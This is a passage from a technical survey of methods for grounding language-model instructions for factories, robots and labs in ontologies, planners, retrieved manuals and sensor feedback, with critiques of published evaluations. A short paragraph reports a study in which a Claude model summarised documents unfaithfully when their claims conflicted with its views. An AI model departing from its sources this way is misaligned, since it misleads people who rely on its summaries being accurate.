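Their system, RecipeMasterLLM, uses a version of Code Llama with 13 billion parameters, which they trained further on 350 robot plans, or "recipes". They gave it four requests, 100 times each, and counted a recipe as usable if the robot's queries about it succeeded:

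| Request | Usable recipes out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Look at the objects on the dining table | 97 |
| Serve a drink | 88 |
| Serve the small red fruit | 76 |
| Clean the dining table | 73 |

If a recipe is unusable, the system tries again. If the attempts were independent, three would yield a usable recipe about 98% of the time, even for the hardest of these requests.

However, "usable" is a low standard. The recipe for cleaning the dining table takes every object found there to `trash_1`. It passes because all the names exist and the robot can look up every location. But the graph does not record which objects people want to keep, so the robot would throw away somebody's mug as well as an apple core.

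The graph used for the fruit request contains no colours or sizes, so the model chose the strawberry from its general knowledge. The query confirmed only that the scene contained a strawberry. This works well when the model's guess is right, but the apple would have passed the same check.

Software can also filter invalid names out of a model's answer without having the model generate a new one. In *Combining Ontological Knowledge and Large Language Model for User-Friendly Service Robots*, Nakajima and Miura (2024) had a simulated home robot fetch objects. If the robot's knowledge base did not determine where to look, Llama 2 suggested furniture where the object was likely to be, and software removed any furniture that the house did not contain. If nothing remained, the robot asked the user.

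The robot completed 80% of its tasks this way, and 97% when Llama 2 could also see the earlier conversation. But the older version of the system, which had no language model and asked the user whenever it was unsure, completed 98%. The main reason for adding the model was to ask fewer questions. (The simulated user always gave the right answer, which flatters the version that asks most.)

### Letting a planner build the sequence

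In the fourth method, the model no longer writes the sequence of actions. It only translates the request into a goal, here `in(workpiece_1, bin_B)`. Software reads the current state from the graph and gives both to a classical planner, which searches for actions that lead from that state to the goal. For the gripper cell, an engineer might define five actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
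|---|---|---|
| `lower` | Lift is up | Lift is down |
| `raise` | Lift is down | Lift is up |
| `travel(x)` | Lift is up | Lift is over x |
| `grip` | Lift is down at the conveyor, gripper is open, workpiece is at the stop | Gripper holds the workpiece |
| `release` | Lift is down at a bin, gripper holds the workpiece | Workpiece is in that bin, gripper is open |

The planner returns `lower`, `grip`, `raise`, `travel(bin_B)`, `lower`, `release`. It cannot put `travel` before `raise`, because the lift would still be down. If the model writes `scrap_bin` in the goal, the planner reports an unknown object, but if the model writes `bin_A`, the planner returns an equally valid sequence that ends in the wrong bin.

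The planner also does only what the goal requires. The goal did not specify the lift's final position, so the lift is still down in the bin after `release`. This hardly affects the next workpiece, since the planner would start from the new state and raise the lift first, but the lowered lift could be a hazard to an operator who reached in to empty the bin.

Nam, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested a system of this kind in *ONTOPLAN*. The system's language models search the graph for the objects a request refers to, ask the user about anything unclear, and write the goal along with any conditions that must hold on the way to it. Every class in the ontology corresponds to a type in the planner's PDDL files, and every relation to a predicate with the same name, so the software doesn't have to translate between two vocabularies.

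The ontology also lets the software deduce facts that nobody has entered. When the robot picks up a toothbrush and moves to the exercise room, the software records only that the robot holds the toothbrush and where the robot is. It deduces that the toothbrush is in the exercise room too. In one building, such deductions expanded 2,908 stated facts to 19,394.

The test had 150 household tasks in models of five buildings, with between 50 and 1,269 objects. Nam and colleagues compared OntoPlan with two earlier systems. SayPlan has a language model search the scene and write the actions itself. DELTA has a language model write the planning problem and then uses the same planner as OntoPlan. All three systems used GPT-4o, started from the same facts and had the same 16 actions. Converted to numbers of tasks, the results were:

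| Out of 150 tasks | OntoPlan | SayPlan | DELTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned a plan | 149 | 99 | 66 |
| Plan was executable | 149 | 58 | 25 |
| Task succeeded | 133 | 41 | 20 |

These correspond to success rates of 0.89, 0.27 and 0.13. DELTA's poor result shows that a planner alone is not enough. In 61 tasks, DELTA returned no plan because the planning problem written by the language model used undeclared objects, mostly rooms, doors and stairs. OntoPlan avoids this by taking the state directly from the graph.

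OntoPlan's 17 failures, by contrast, were grounding failures and omissions by the language model. In 13 tasks, the model matched the user's words to the wrong object or place. For example, it matched "the study" to a bedroom instead of the home office, and in another task it chose the wrong one of two dining tables. In two more tasks it left out part of the goal, in one it omitted the user's request that the robot avoid a corridor, and in the last it produced no valid goal. The planner carried out the faulty goals without error.

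Nam and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. When they put the entire scene in the prompt instead of letting the model search the graph, success was 87%, which is not a statistically significant change. The main benefit of searching was lower token use, since tasks in the largest scenes used almost four times as many tokens without it. When GPT-4o wrote the actions in place of the planner, success fell to 31%.

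That last comparison is a little unfair to the language model. It had to write the whole sequence in one call, without error messages, whereas the full system could revise a failed plan. GPT-4o is also an old model, and the best current ones plan about as well as classical planners. A newer model might close much of the gap, but it would still lack the planner's guarantee that each action's preconditions hold.

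Twenty additional tasks were ambiguous or impossible requests, ten of each. OntoPlan reached the goal in eight of the ambiguous tasks when a person answered its questions, but in only one when an automatic reply told it to make reasonable assumptions. It asked about nine of the impossible requests. The exception was a request to turn on a book in the bedroom. OntoPlan planned to switch on a lamp instead and raised no question, because a lamp can be switched on.

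### Does an ontology eliminate hallucination?

Babaei Giglou, Burbach and colleagues (2025) put an ontology of pizzas in the prompt and asked models 51 questions about pizza. Answers improved, but the models could still ignore what was in the prompt, so the phrase "Hard-Coding Truth into LLMs" in the subtitle of their paper, *Beyond Statistical Parroting*, overstates what the method does. The ontology was also the standard for judging the answers, so the test largely measured whether the models agreed with something they had just been shown.

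Chethan's claim that ontology grounding eliminates invented identifiers has a much better basis, at least for systems that enforce a list. If software refuses every identifier that is not on the list, no invented one can reach the database. This would hold for any model and any number of questions, provided the software has no bugs, so the zero in the experiment follows from the design. It isn't an estimate of a rate. (What a run of zero errors can prove when there is no such guarantee is a question for a later section.)

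The 72 correct results do measure how well the model chose, because nothing in the design forced it to pick S4 instead of S3 for the bonding station. The results are encouraging, but the questions were deliberately ordinary and unambiguous, and five of the six simulated operations had only six stations.

The same distinction applies to OntoPlan. All 149 plans were executable, but the evaluation checked them against the same preconditions and effects that the planner had used to build them. A failure would have meant a bug in the software, and the result does not show that a robot could carry out the plans in a real house. The 133 successes are more informative, because the language model had to work out what the user wanted.

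For the scrap bin request, the four methods compare like this:

| Error | Vocabulary in prompt | Restricted output | Query afterwards | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invents `scrap_bin` | Less likely | Impossible | Rejected | Rejected |
| Chooses bin A | Less likely if the prompt gives purposes | Possible | Possible unless a rule forbids it | Possible |
| Misses or misorders a step | Possible | Possible | Possible unless a query covers it | Impossible if the action definitions are right |
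| Follows a wrong fact in the graph | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |

An ontology can therefore guarantee that instructions contain no hallucinated names, which is better than making them rare. But it can't prevent every grounding failure, so a factory can still get wrong instructions from a system with a 0% hallucination rate.

Choosing the right name probably also becomes harder as the list grows. Chethan states that models can handle larger lists without losing accuracy, but the largest list tested had 14 stations, and a real plant may have thousands of pieces of equipment. OntoPlan's success rate was 92% in the smallest scenes, 90% in the middle ones and 84% in the largest, which have around a thousand objects each. This decline is fairly mild for a more than tenfold increase in objects, and with only 50 tasks of each size, it could be partly chance.

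### Graphs that are out of date or incomplete

Suppose the day shift swaps the bins' roles, so that bin A now takes the scrap, and nobody updates the graph until noon. Requests for the scrap bin still go to bin B that morning. The names exist, the rules hold and the planner's sequence is correct, so none of the four methods detects the error. Without the graph, the model might have generated a clarifying question instead.

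An incomplete graph causes the opposite problem, which gets worse the more strictly the software enforces the graph. If a technician installs bin C but does not add it to the graph, the software will reject a correct instruction to use it. If the model's output is restricted to items in the graph, the model cannot even write that instruction.

Software can also load the wrong graph. In the Siemens experiment, S4 is the bonding station in the aircraft factory and the tablet press in the pharmaceutical one, so a query for S4 is valid in either graph. Chethan's design requires every call in a conversation to use the same version of the ontology. This prevents two agents from working with different definitions, but it does not ensure that the shared version matches the plant.

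The experiments with the best results mostly avoided these problems by assuming a perfect graph. In OntoPlan's tests, all the facts came from annotated building models, not from cameras or other sensors. Nam and colleagues acknowledge this and present their results as evidence about planning, not about robots working on their own in real buildings. They add that an ontology can be used to infer new facts from known ones, but cannot by itself recover something nobody has observed. Similarly, the Siemens simulator generated its factory from the ontology, so the ontology included every station.

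A less obvious risk is that a planner can introduce errors when it updates the graph. After solving one part of a task, OntoPlan simulates the effects of the actions and writes them into the graph, so that the next part starts from the new state. This works when every action succeeds. In the gripper cell, the software would have to wait for `PartHeld` before recording that the gripper holds `workpiece_1`. Otherwise the graph would be wrong whenever the jaws closed on nothing.

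Ud Din and colleagues tested their robot in more realistic conditions than the others did. It found objects with a camera, and in some trials new obstacles appeared or somebody moved a plate. The robot then updated its description of the scene and made a new plan. However, its ontology did not change, so it would have had no rules for an unfamiliar kind of object.

### The work of building a graph

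Chethan's system needs a file of 700 to 770 lines for each industry, with 45 required entries, including stations, products, failure codes and operators' certificates. Gathering the information for a file took one to three days, and writing it took about four to eight hours more. These factories were invented, with few stations and tidy records, so a real plant would probably take longer.

In an old plant, most of the work would be finding out what is there. Chethan gives the example of a single temperature sensor with three names: TT-4201 among process engineers, the address %IW64 in the PLC program, and ReflowZone4 in the production software. Unless the graph connects them, a model may treat them as three sensors. Old plants also have PLC variables that no longer do anything and undocumented settings. People may also disagree about definitions. For example, two departments may calculate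 "cycle time" differently, and no software can settle that for them.

Some of the information already exists in machine-readable form. Many modern machines publish descriptions of their parts and signals through the OPC UA standard, and engineering tools can export plant layouts in the AutomationML format. Chethan suggests importing from both and expects this to take weeks rather than months, but has not built the importer.

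How much of this work is worth doing depends on what the graph is for. Chethan's system consists of ordinary Python data structures and mostly checks whether an identifier is in a set, so it is not an ontology in the strict sense. For a cell with two bins and eight sensors, a list like this, with a short description beside each name, would prevent most invented names with almost no effort. Formal rules become worth writing when software uses them to reject a wrong choice or to plan.

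A planner then needs its own definitions in addition to the graph. Nam and colleagues designed their definitions so that a new building needs only new facts, as long as its objects fit the existing classes. A new ability takes more work: if the gripper cell gained a vacuum gripper for flat parts, an engineer would have to add it to the ontology and define an action for it, with preconditions and effects. Until then, the planner would report that the cell cannot pick up a flat part, even with the new gripper attached to the lift.

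## Grounding instructions in manuals and other retrieved documents

Few factories have a knowledge graph of every machine, but most have manuals and years of repair records. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) uses these documents as they are, which saves the work of modelling the machine first. But prose cannot restrict a model's output the way a list of identifiers can, and the answer can go wrong at more points.

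### From question to answer

Suppose the gripper cell has stopped in step 3, and a technician asks, "The jaws have a part but `PartHeld` stays off. How do I replace the sensor?" The procedure on page 41 of the gripper's manual is to shut off the compressed air, unplug the old sensor, fit the new one and tighten its screws to 3.2 newton metres.

A typical RAG system has cut the manuals into passages in advance and turned each passage into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The system turns the question into numbers too and adds the four or five closest passages to the prompt. Here is what can go wrong:

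| Failure | In the example |
|---|---|
| The page is missing | Nobody has uploaded the gripper's manual |
| The search does not find the page | The manual calls the sensor a "workpiece detector" |
| The search finds a page for another variant | The page describes a larger gripper with a metal sensor housing, which needs 9 newton metres |
| The model misreads the page | The answer leaves out the compressed air |
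| The model overrides the page | The answer gives the usual torque for a steel screw of that size |
| The page is wrong | A typing error has turned 3.2 into 32 |

*Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (2024) gave an early list of the ways these systems fail, starting with questions that the documents cannot answer.

### Missing pages and failed searches

When the documents don't contain the requested procedure, the model should say so. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) uses the term "abstention failure" for cases where the model answers anyway and gets it wrong.

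Rossi, Mariani and colleagues (2026), in *Where is My Troubleshooting Procedure?*, measured how often this happens with manuals from the shipbuilder Fincantieri. They chose 25 faults and asked about each in four ways, using either the manual's own terms or vaguer synonyms, and either naming the right document or not. They then removed the procedures from the collection and asked again. These are the shares of wrong answers from the best of their models, which they checked by hand:

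| Question | Procedure in the collection | Procedure removed |
|---|---|---|
| Manual's terms, document named | 8% | 52% |
| Synonyms, document named | 36% | 52% |
| Manual's terms, no document named | 36% | 68% |
| Synonyms, no document named | 56% | 72% |

"Wrong" here means unrelated to the real procedure. Answers that left out steps count separately, and even with the best kind of question, only 64% of answers included every step. The models were small enough for the company to run on its own computers, so a leading model would probably do better.

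Rossi and colleagues see a benefit in the results in the right-hand column, because up to 48% of the answers still contained some or all of the correct steps. Those steps could help an experienced engineer facing an undocumented fault. But the results were about as good when the collection was empty (56% to 72% wrong), so the model probably guessed many of the steps from general knowledge, since a step like "Check the cable" suits many faults. An operator can't tell a lucky guess from a documented procedure unless the software shows its sources, and Rossi and colleagues recommend that it always show them.

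The automatic measures in the same study missed much of this. Scores from three language models that graded the answers fell only mildly as the questions became vaguer. A score based on shared wording fell by only 10% when the procedures were removed. The paper concludes from this that the model could still suggest the right procedure in the vast majority of cases, but the hand check contradicts that.

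Searches often miss the right passage even when the manual contains it. Searches using the manual's own terms included the right passage among the four retrieved 41% of the time, but those using synonyms did so only 19% of the time. The search never found the right passage for five of the 25 faults, whatever the settings.

Better search software does much better than this. Ha, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Technician Search Burden*, built a system for the 961-page maintenance manual of the Cessna 172, a light aircraft. It compares the question with an image of each page, so it can also find drawings and tables. Over 400 questions, the right page came first 69% of the time and was among the first five 93% of the time. For questions about diagrams, the figures were 47% and 84%. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the questions from the manual itself, and technicians may not use the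 manual's words. (One manufacturer's "washer" can be another's "spacer".)

One of the failed searches shows what the remaining 7% can mean. Asked how to remove a VHF antenna, the system missed page 337, which has the instructions, and returned page 338, which has only a drawing. GPT-4.1 then made up a procedure from the drawing. The real one has three steps:

1. Set the master switch to off.
2. Remove the four screws and washers.
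3. Pull the antenna away from the fuselage to disconnect the cable.

The model's version omits the master switch and has the technician disconnect the cable before removing the screws. It also refers to the drawings, so a technician who looked them up would find a real antenna and screws. Ha and colleagues report that the system's answers were on average 87% similar in meaning to the manual's, but a similarity score doesn't measure how many answers a technician could safely follow.

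### Pages for another variant

Manuals for two versions of a machine may differ in only a few numbers. Their embeddings are then almost identical, so the search can't reliably pick the right manual.

Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst (2025), in *VersionRAG*, tested retrieval from documentation covering several versions of the same software. A search for a question about version 15.14.0 of a program also retrieved similar passages from versions 14 and 16, and the model had to work out which applied. Ordinary RAG correctly answered 11 of 20 questions about a particular version. Their system, which labels every passage with its version and searches only the matching ones, answered all 20 correctly.

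The same fix should work for machines if the software can find out which gripper model the technician means, either from the cell's records or by asking. Unannounced changes are harder to detect. When Huwiler and colleagues asked about changes that no change log mentioned, their system found six out of ten. A manufacturer that quietly lowers a torque value in a new edition of the manual creates the same problem.

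### Pages that the model misreads or overrides

A model can retrieve the right page and still give the wrong answer. *Analyzing Quality-Latency-Resource Trade-offs in a Technical Documentation RAG Assistant Using LoRA Adaptation* (2026) sorted 100 errors made by an assistant for software documentation. In 53 of them, the model failed to reproduce a command, name, version or other exact value, and in 24 it gave only part of the answer. At most 23 were failed searches. This pattern is worrying for repair work, where a torque value must be exact to be useful.

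A model may also replace specific details with general ones. In an example from *Less Is More* (2026), a question about a car engine required information from two manuals. A small model gave standard advice about engine control units, which didn't answer the question because it left out the engine's 94-pin connector and the labels for each cylinder's injector.

It is less clear whether models deliberately depart from a page they disagree with. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), a Claude Sonnet model summarised documents, some of which made claims that conflicted with its views. It reported only 67% of those claims as written. When it reasoned step by step first, the figure fell to 10%, partly because it often treated the document as a parody or a thought experiment.

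*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) found that false facts had almost no effect on how faithfully nine open-weight models turned lists of facts into text. They lowered faithfulness scores by about 1% of the scale according to one judge model, and by three to four times as much according to another that scored the same texts. Neither experiment used repair manuals. The risk is probably greatest where a manual departs from common practice, as with the torque of 3.2 newton metres for a plastic housing.

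### How Bosch matches questions to repair records

Bosch's maintenance assistant, SuSi-RAG, addresses the search problem with a knowledge graph. Zhang and colleagues give an example where ordinary search fails. A station keeps producing bad welds even after a technician replaces the electrodes. A search for similar text returns documents about electrodes, but the actual cause is a failed cylinder. It stops a gripper from tightening, so the part sits in the wrong position and the weld goes wrong.

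In SuSi-RAG, a language model (GPT-4.5 in the pilot) first classifies whether the question is about maintenance and extracts up to six kinds of facts. From "Station S1 alarmed component C2: axis stopped. Crash.", it extracts the station, the component and a description of the fault. It leaves the process, production line and error code blank because they are not in the question. The extracted facts make up the question's graph.

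The software then scores every record against the question. Names and codes that follow a fixed pattern either match (1) or don't (0), while descriptions get a similarity between their embeddings. Maintenance experts set the weight of each fact. In simplified notation:

```
raw score   = sum of (weight × match) / total weight of the facts in the record
final score = raw score / (1 + 1/matched − 1/all)
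```

`matched` is the number of facts in the record that the question also contains, and `all` is the number of possible facts, here six. Suppose that the technician's question about the gripper cell names station S1 and gripper G1. The software compares it with two invented records:

| Fact | Weight | Match in record 1 | Match in record 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the fault | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
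| Component | 0.15 | 1 | blank |
| Error code | 0.15 | not in the question | blank |
| Station | 0.10 | 1 | blank |
| Process | 0.10 | not in the question | blank |
| Line | 0.10 | not in the question | blank |
| **Raw score** | | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| **Final score** | | 0.49 | 0.44 |

Record 1 has all six facts, so the total weight is 1 and its raw score is 0.40 × 0.80 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.57. Record 2 contains nothing but a description. Its raw score is 0.40 × 0.80 / 0.40 = 0.80, which would put it first even though nobody knows which machine it refers to. The second formula corrects this. It divides record 1's score by 1 + 1/3 − 1/6, or 1.17, and record 2's by 1 + 1 − 1/6, or 1.83. (The paper defines `all` as the number of facts in the record. Counting only the facts that someone has filled in would leave record 2 with no penalty, so the example counts all six.)

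The station has a weight of only 0.10, so a record from the wrong station can rank above one from the right station if its description's similarity to the question is more than 0.25 higher. Bosch may well want this, because a repair on a similar station can be useful, and one of the paper's model answers includes an instruction to compare settings between stations. But the low weight also makes the wrong-variant error possible.

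After scoring the records, the software ranks the best ones again in two other ways, by comparing words and by using a neural network that processes the question and each record together. The software then merges the three rankings, fetches the full graph of the chosen event and gives a shortened version to the language model, which writes the answer. The answer includes links to the source documents.

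### The Bosch pilot

For the pilot, experts put together 26 real maintenance questions with reference answers. Zhang and colleagues compared SuSi-RAG with an ordinary RAG system that also re-ranked its results:

| Measure | Ordinary RAG | SuSi-RAG without re-ranking | SuSi-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct document first | 16 of 26 | 18 of 26 | 25 of 26 |
| Correct document in first three | 24 of 26 | 25 of 26 | 26 of 26 |
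| Expert score for answers | 44.9% | not given | 84.1% |
| Key points included | 38.0% | not given | 79.6% |
| Similarity to reference answer | 73.2% | not given | 83.2% |

This is a large improvement, and SuSi-RAG correctly answered every question that the older system had got right. The graph's contribution is less clear. Graph matching alone put the correct document first in only two more cases than ordinary RAG, which could easily be chance. Most of the gain appeared when re-ranking was added, and the study did not test the expert weights or the penalty separately.

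A specialist scored each answer from 0 to 3, so the expert score of 84.1% means 58 of 69 possible points on 23 questions, not that 84.1% of the answers were correct. Three other questions were excluded, one because the experts had overlooked an answer and two because they were added to the set too late. The automatic similarity measure again understated the difference between the two systems, at 10 points compared with 39 in the expert scores.

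### Eight months on the production line

By April 2026, users on the production line had flagged 529 of SuSi-RAG's 10,664 answers. Maintenance experts confirmed that 400 of the flagged answers were wrong, or 3.75% of all answers.

The 3.75% error rate is a minimum because nobody checked the other 10,135 answers. If 5% of those were also wrong, the true error rate would be 8.5%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and call 96.25% an upper bound on accuracy.

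Users probably missed some errors. Flagging is optional, and a technician who has got the machine running again may not report a useless step. *FlowExtract* (2026), a paper on extracting procedures from maintenance flowcharts, cites research showing that people who check automated output often accept wrong results and notice missing information more easily than false information.

The pilot also suggests that the true error rate in production is higher than 3.75%. SuSi-RAG's answers lost 11 points in the pilot, and a single answer can lose at most three, so at least four of the 23 answers (17%) were not fully correct. That share may overstate the error rate in production, since the pilot questions may have been harder and an incomplete answer isn't necessarily a wrong one.

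The flags also show plant engineers which stations have no records in the graph and which questions match no past repair. One station had 72 such questions. Missing records are probably the easiest failure to fix once engineers know about them, and engineers can start by adding the ones that technicians ask for most.

### Adding tools and warnings after the text

SuSi-RAG retrieves facts and leaves the model to write them up, so the model can still garble a value. Holvoet, van Bekkum and de Vries (2025), in *An Approach to Automated Instruction Generation with Grounding Using LLMs and RAG*, reversed the order. Their system, developed at the Dutch research organisation TNO, turns a rambling explanation of an assembly job into short steps for a worker:

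1. A language model reads a paragraph of the explanation and writes the steps.
2. For each step, a search finds the most similar action in an ontology of the assembly process.
3. Software looks up the components, tools and warnings that belong to that action and attaches them to the step.

Writing the steps before looking up the tools and warnings makes sense here because nobody knows in advance how many steps a paragraph contains or how much to look up. This order also means that the worker sees the tools and warnings exactly as an engineer entered them in the ontology, so the model can't change a 2.5-millimetre hex key to a 3-millimetre one.

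Holvoet and colleagues tried this on the assembly of a TurtleBot, a small educational robot. They report that it worked better than ordinary RAG, but they tested only one product and give examples instead of an error rate. The model, a compressed version of one based on Llama 2, also tended to continue past the last real step, adding relevant but wrong steps until it reached its length limit. Showing it one example of a good answer helped, but adding more examples or changing the settings did not.

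These extra steps are a particular problem for this design because the search in step 2 always returns the most similar action, however poor the match. An invented step could therefore come back with real tools and a real warning attached, which would make it look more trustworthy. A newer model would probably stop at the right point, but the system would still need a way to reject a step that doesn't closely match any action.

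### When the manual itself is wrong

All the methods so far treat the document as correct, but manuals contain errors, and translation can introduce more. In *INVAR-Agri*, Oksanen (2026) planted realistic errors in translations of farm machinery manuals that each exist in 16 to 26 languages. A service interval of 30 hours became 300, a torque of 85 newton metres became a force of 85 newtons, and "must not be connected" became "may be connected".

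Such translation errors were difficult to find automatically. When a small language model trained on the manufacturer's manuals translated the faulty text back into English, it often restored the original meaning, so an English-speaking reviewer would have seen nothing wrong. A model trained to compare the translation directly with the original caught most of the planted errors, but most of its alerts on real Finnish translations were false.

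A RAG system will usually pass such errors on, especially if the model has no other knowledge of the subject. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) gave models questions about news events, along with a passage that stated a false answer. GPT-5.1 repeated the false answer 43% of the time for events that its training data could have covered and 92% for later ones. The torque for one sensor housing resembles the later events in that the model has no other knowledge to check it against.

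Asking the model to check the passage can make its answers worse. When a prompt told GPT-5.1 to assess the passage's reliability and then either answer from it or abstain, the model repeated 75% of the false answers about the earlier events. It also got fewer questions right when the passage was true (63%, down from 92%), mostly because it abstained. The check itself may not be the cause. In a separate comparison on recent events, telling models to give the passage priority led to more false answers, and adding the check reduced the number.

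A related instruction, to use only the documents provided, is a common way to stop models from inventing things. Amamou, Gagnon and colleagues (2026) tested it with false documents in *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph*. GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, answered 96% of their questions correctly with no documents. Given false documents and this instruction, it answered none correctly. When the prompt also allowed it to use its own knowledge, it answered 35% correctly. The strict instruction is still sensible when the manual is correct, since a torque value from the model's own knowledge is likely to be worse than the manual's.

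### Faulty laboratory protocols

Laboratory protocols have the same weakness, because the people who write them often leave out things that a colleague would know. *LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou et al., 2026) describes a system that looks for errors in a protocol before translating it into instructions for machines and people. One part proposes a correction, and another checks that it solves the problem without changing the rest of the protocol. If the correction fails, the system tries again, up to 12 times. It records each change and is meant to refer a question to a scientist when the protocol can't settle it.

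To test it, they took sound biology protocols and introduced one error into each. There were four kinds, with 500 protocols for each kind. The models had to identify the kind of error and repair it. In the table, the first number is the percentage of errors that the model classified correctly, and the second is a repair score out of 100:

| Defect | Example | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | LabCompiler |
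|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing step | Nothing stops the labelling reaction before the cells are washed | 78 / 39 | 80 / 39 | 94 / 44 |
| Vague instruction | "An appropriate amount of buffer" instead of 500 microlitres | 47 / 25 | 48 / 27 | 64 / 35 |
| Wrong value or reagent | Incubation at 4 °C instead of 37 °C | 79 / 61 | 73 / 53 | 86 / 64 |
| Contradictory steps | Reagents for a different number of samples than the protocol prepared | 54 / 56 | 48 / 55 | 67 / 72 |

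Two language models set the repair score by giving each repair 0, 1 or 2 points. LabCompiler runs on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and for these results it used a memory of lessons from 400 practice protocols. Without that memory, it was only slightly better on average than the best of the other models.

The models usually recognised that a step was missing but were poor at restoring it. Restoring a step is difficult because it needs its own quantities and times, which the protocol may not indicate. Vague instructions are even harder to repair. If someone has replaced "500 microlitres" with "an appropriate amount", a model that supplies a number is guessing. Asking the scientist may be the best response, but the scoring gives no points for unresolved defects.

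Every protocol in the test contained an error, so the scores don't measure how often a model would "correct" a protocol that was already right. A laboratory would want to know this before letting software edit its procedures.

Li and colleagues also collected 259 naturally occurring errors from protocols that student teams wrote for the synthetic biology competition iGEM. LabCompiler classified 77% of these correctly and had a repair score of 56, compared with 44% and 40 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro on its own. So the method works on real mistakes too, though many of its repairs were incomplete or wrong.

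Once it has a corrected protocol, LabCompiler breaks it down into 26 standard kinds of action, such as moving liquid or sealing a plate. It then assigns groups of actions to one of 45 supported devices or to a person, and writes code for the devices. The results for this stage were:

| Measure | Best single model | LabCompiler |
|---|---|---|
| Work assigned to the right device or to a person | 63.2% | 74.7% |
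| Device code that is executable | 50.4% | 63.3% |
| Code fidelity, out of 100 | 46.4 | 53.8 |

Code counts as executable if it respects the device's limits and passes a simulation where one is available. Two language models graded code fidelity, which is whether each program performed the right actions, kept to the experiment's conditions and followed its logic. More than a third of the automated work had no usable code, and the low fidelity score means a program could pass the device checks and still carry out the wrong experiment. The study did not run any of the programs on real samples.

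## Grounding instructions in what the machine can do and senses now

A correct manual and an accurate knowledge graph don't describe the current state of the gripper cell. The instruction `place(workpiece_1, bin_A)` names a real part and a real bin, but it is only useful if the jaws are holding the workpiece. The software therefore needs an estimate of what the machine can do in its present state before each movement, and evidence afterwards that the movement worked.

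### SayCan

SayCan was an influential early attempt to provide such an estimate. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues introduced it in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022), using a one-armed mobile robot in an office kitchen. The robot had a fixed list of skills, such as "find a sponge", and the software chose among them in a loop:

1. For each skill, a language model (Google's PaLM) gives the probability that the skill's description comes next, after the request and the steps so far.
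2. For each skill, another neural network estimates from the camera image the chance that the robot could complete it now. The network learned this from practice attempts that scored 1 for success and 0 for failure.
3. The software multiplies the two numbers, and the robot carries out the skill with the highest product.
4. The software adds that skill to the list of steps and starts again, until the chosen step is "done".

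Suppose an operator types "Put this one in bin A" while the workpiece lies at the end stop and the gripper is empty. With made-up numbers, three of the possible actions might score as follows:

| Action | Model's preference | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place the workpiece in bin A | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.012 |
| Pick up the workpiece | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.315 |
| Run the conveyor | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.050 |

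A system that used only the language model's score would try to place a workpiece that the gripper isn't holding, while one that used only the success estimate would run the conveyor, which is almost certain to work but does nothing for the request. When the two scores are multiplied, picking up the workpiece ranks highest.

Ahn and colleagues tried 101 requests in a mock kitchen, where the robot had learned its skills, and in a real one. Human raters judged 84% of the plans correct in the mock kitchen and 81% in the real one. The robot carried out 74% of the requests in the mock kitchen and 60% in the real one. Without the success estimates, 67% of the plans were correct. The estimates helped most with 11 requests that depended on the robot's current state, such as putting a can on the counter when the robot might already be holding it. SayCan planned seven of these correctly, compared with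 two for the language model alone.

The language model caused 65% of the errors, often by stopping after the robot had brought one of two things. PaLM is out of date, and a current model would probably make fewer such mistakes. But a better language model would not help when a skill fails during execution. When Ahn and colleagues added skills for handling drawers, all 21 plans were correct, but the robot carried out only a third of them.

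The estimate also predicts only whether the next skill will succeed, and the list of steps does not record whether it did. Suppose the jaws close on nothing. The software still adds "pick up the workpiece" to the list, so the language model might give a probability of 0.98 to placing the workpiece and 0.01 to picking it up again. Even if the other network detects the empty gripper and estimates the chance of placing the workpiece successfully at only 0.02, the product for placing is 0.0196, compared with 0.009 for picking up. The robot then goes to bin A with nothing in its jaws. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that SayCan does not easily react when a skill fails despite a high estimate.

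### Commanding an action and confirming it

The fixed-wait program described by Kim and colleagues also treats a command as if it were a result. In the gripper cell, it might look like this:

```
CloseTimer(IN := (Step = 3), PT := T#400ms);
CASE Step OF
  3: GripperClose := TRUE;
     IF CloseTimer.Q THEN Step := 4; END_IF;
  4: LiftDown := FALSE;
     IF LiftIsUp THEN Step := 5; END_IF;
END_CASE;
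```

`CloseTimer` is a standard timer whose output `Q` becomes TRUE once step 3 has lasted 400 milliseconds. That is enough time when the jaws close in 300 milliseconds. If the air pressure drops and they take 600 milliseconds, the lift starts to rise while they are still closing, and the workpiece stays on the conveyor.

The corrected program waits for the sensor:

```
CloseTimer(IN := (Step = 3), PT := T#2s);
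CASE Step OF
  3:  GripperClose := TRUE;
      IF PartHeld THEN Step := 4;
      ELSIF CloseTimer.Q THEN Step := 90; END_IF;
  4:  LiftDown := FALSE;
      IF NOT PartHeld THEN Step := 90;
      ELSIF LiftIsUp THEN Step := 5; END_IF;
  90: Fault := TRUE;
END_CASE;
```

The program now continues when `PartHeld` is true and gives up when the timer runs out. Step 4 keeps checking `PartHeld` because the workpiece can slip out on the way up. `Fault` is a program variable that an engineer could display on the operator's screen.

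The program also has to wait for the right sensor signal. The simulated grippers in Kim and colleagues' benchmark can have separate signals for "closed" and "holding". A gripper counts as holding only if its jaws have finished closing with the workpiece in a suitable position. A program that waited for "closed" would avoid the timing error but would still lift an empty gripper if somebody had knocked the workpiece aside.

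Robots controlled by language models have the same problem. In an example from *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026), a DeepSeek model moved a gripper to within 2.8 millimetres of the position it had requested above a ball. But four later checks showed that the gripper was not holding the ball, which had moved.

### How often to check

A PLC can check `PartHeld` every 10 milliseconds, but a language model takes seconds to reply, so a workpiece that slips out of the jaws will hit the floor before the model can respond. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested different ways for models to control robot arms. In simulation, it delayed every reply by eight seconds, based on about 4,000 measured responses.

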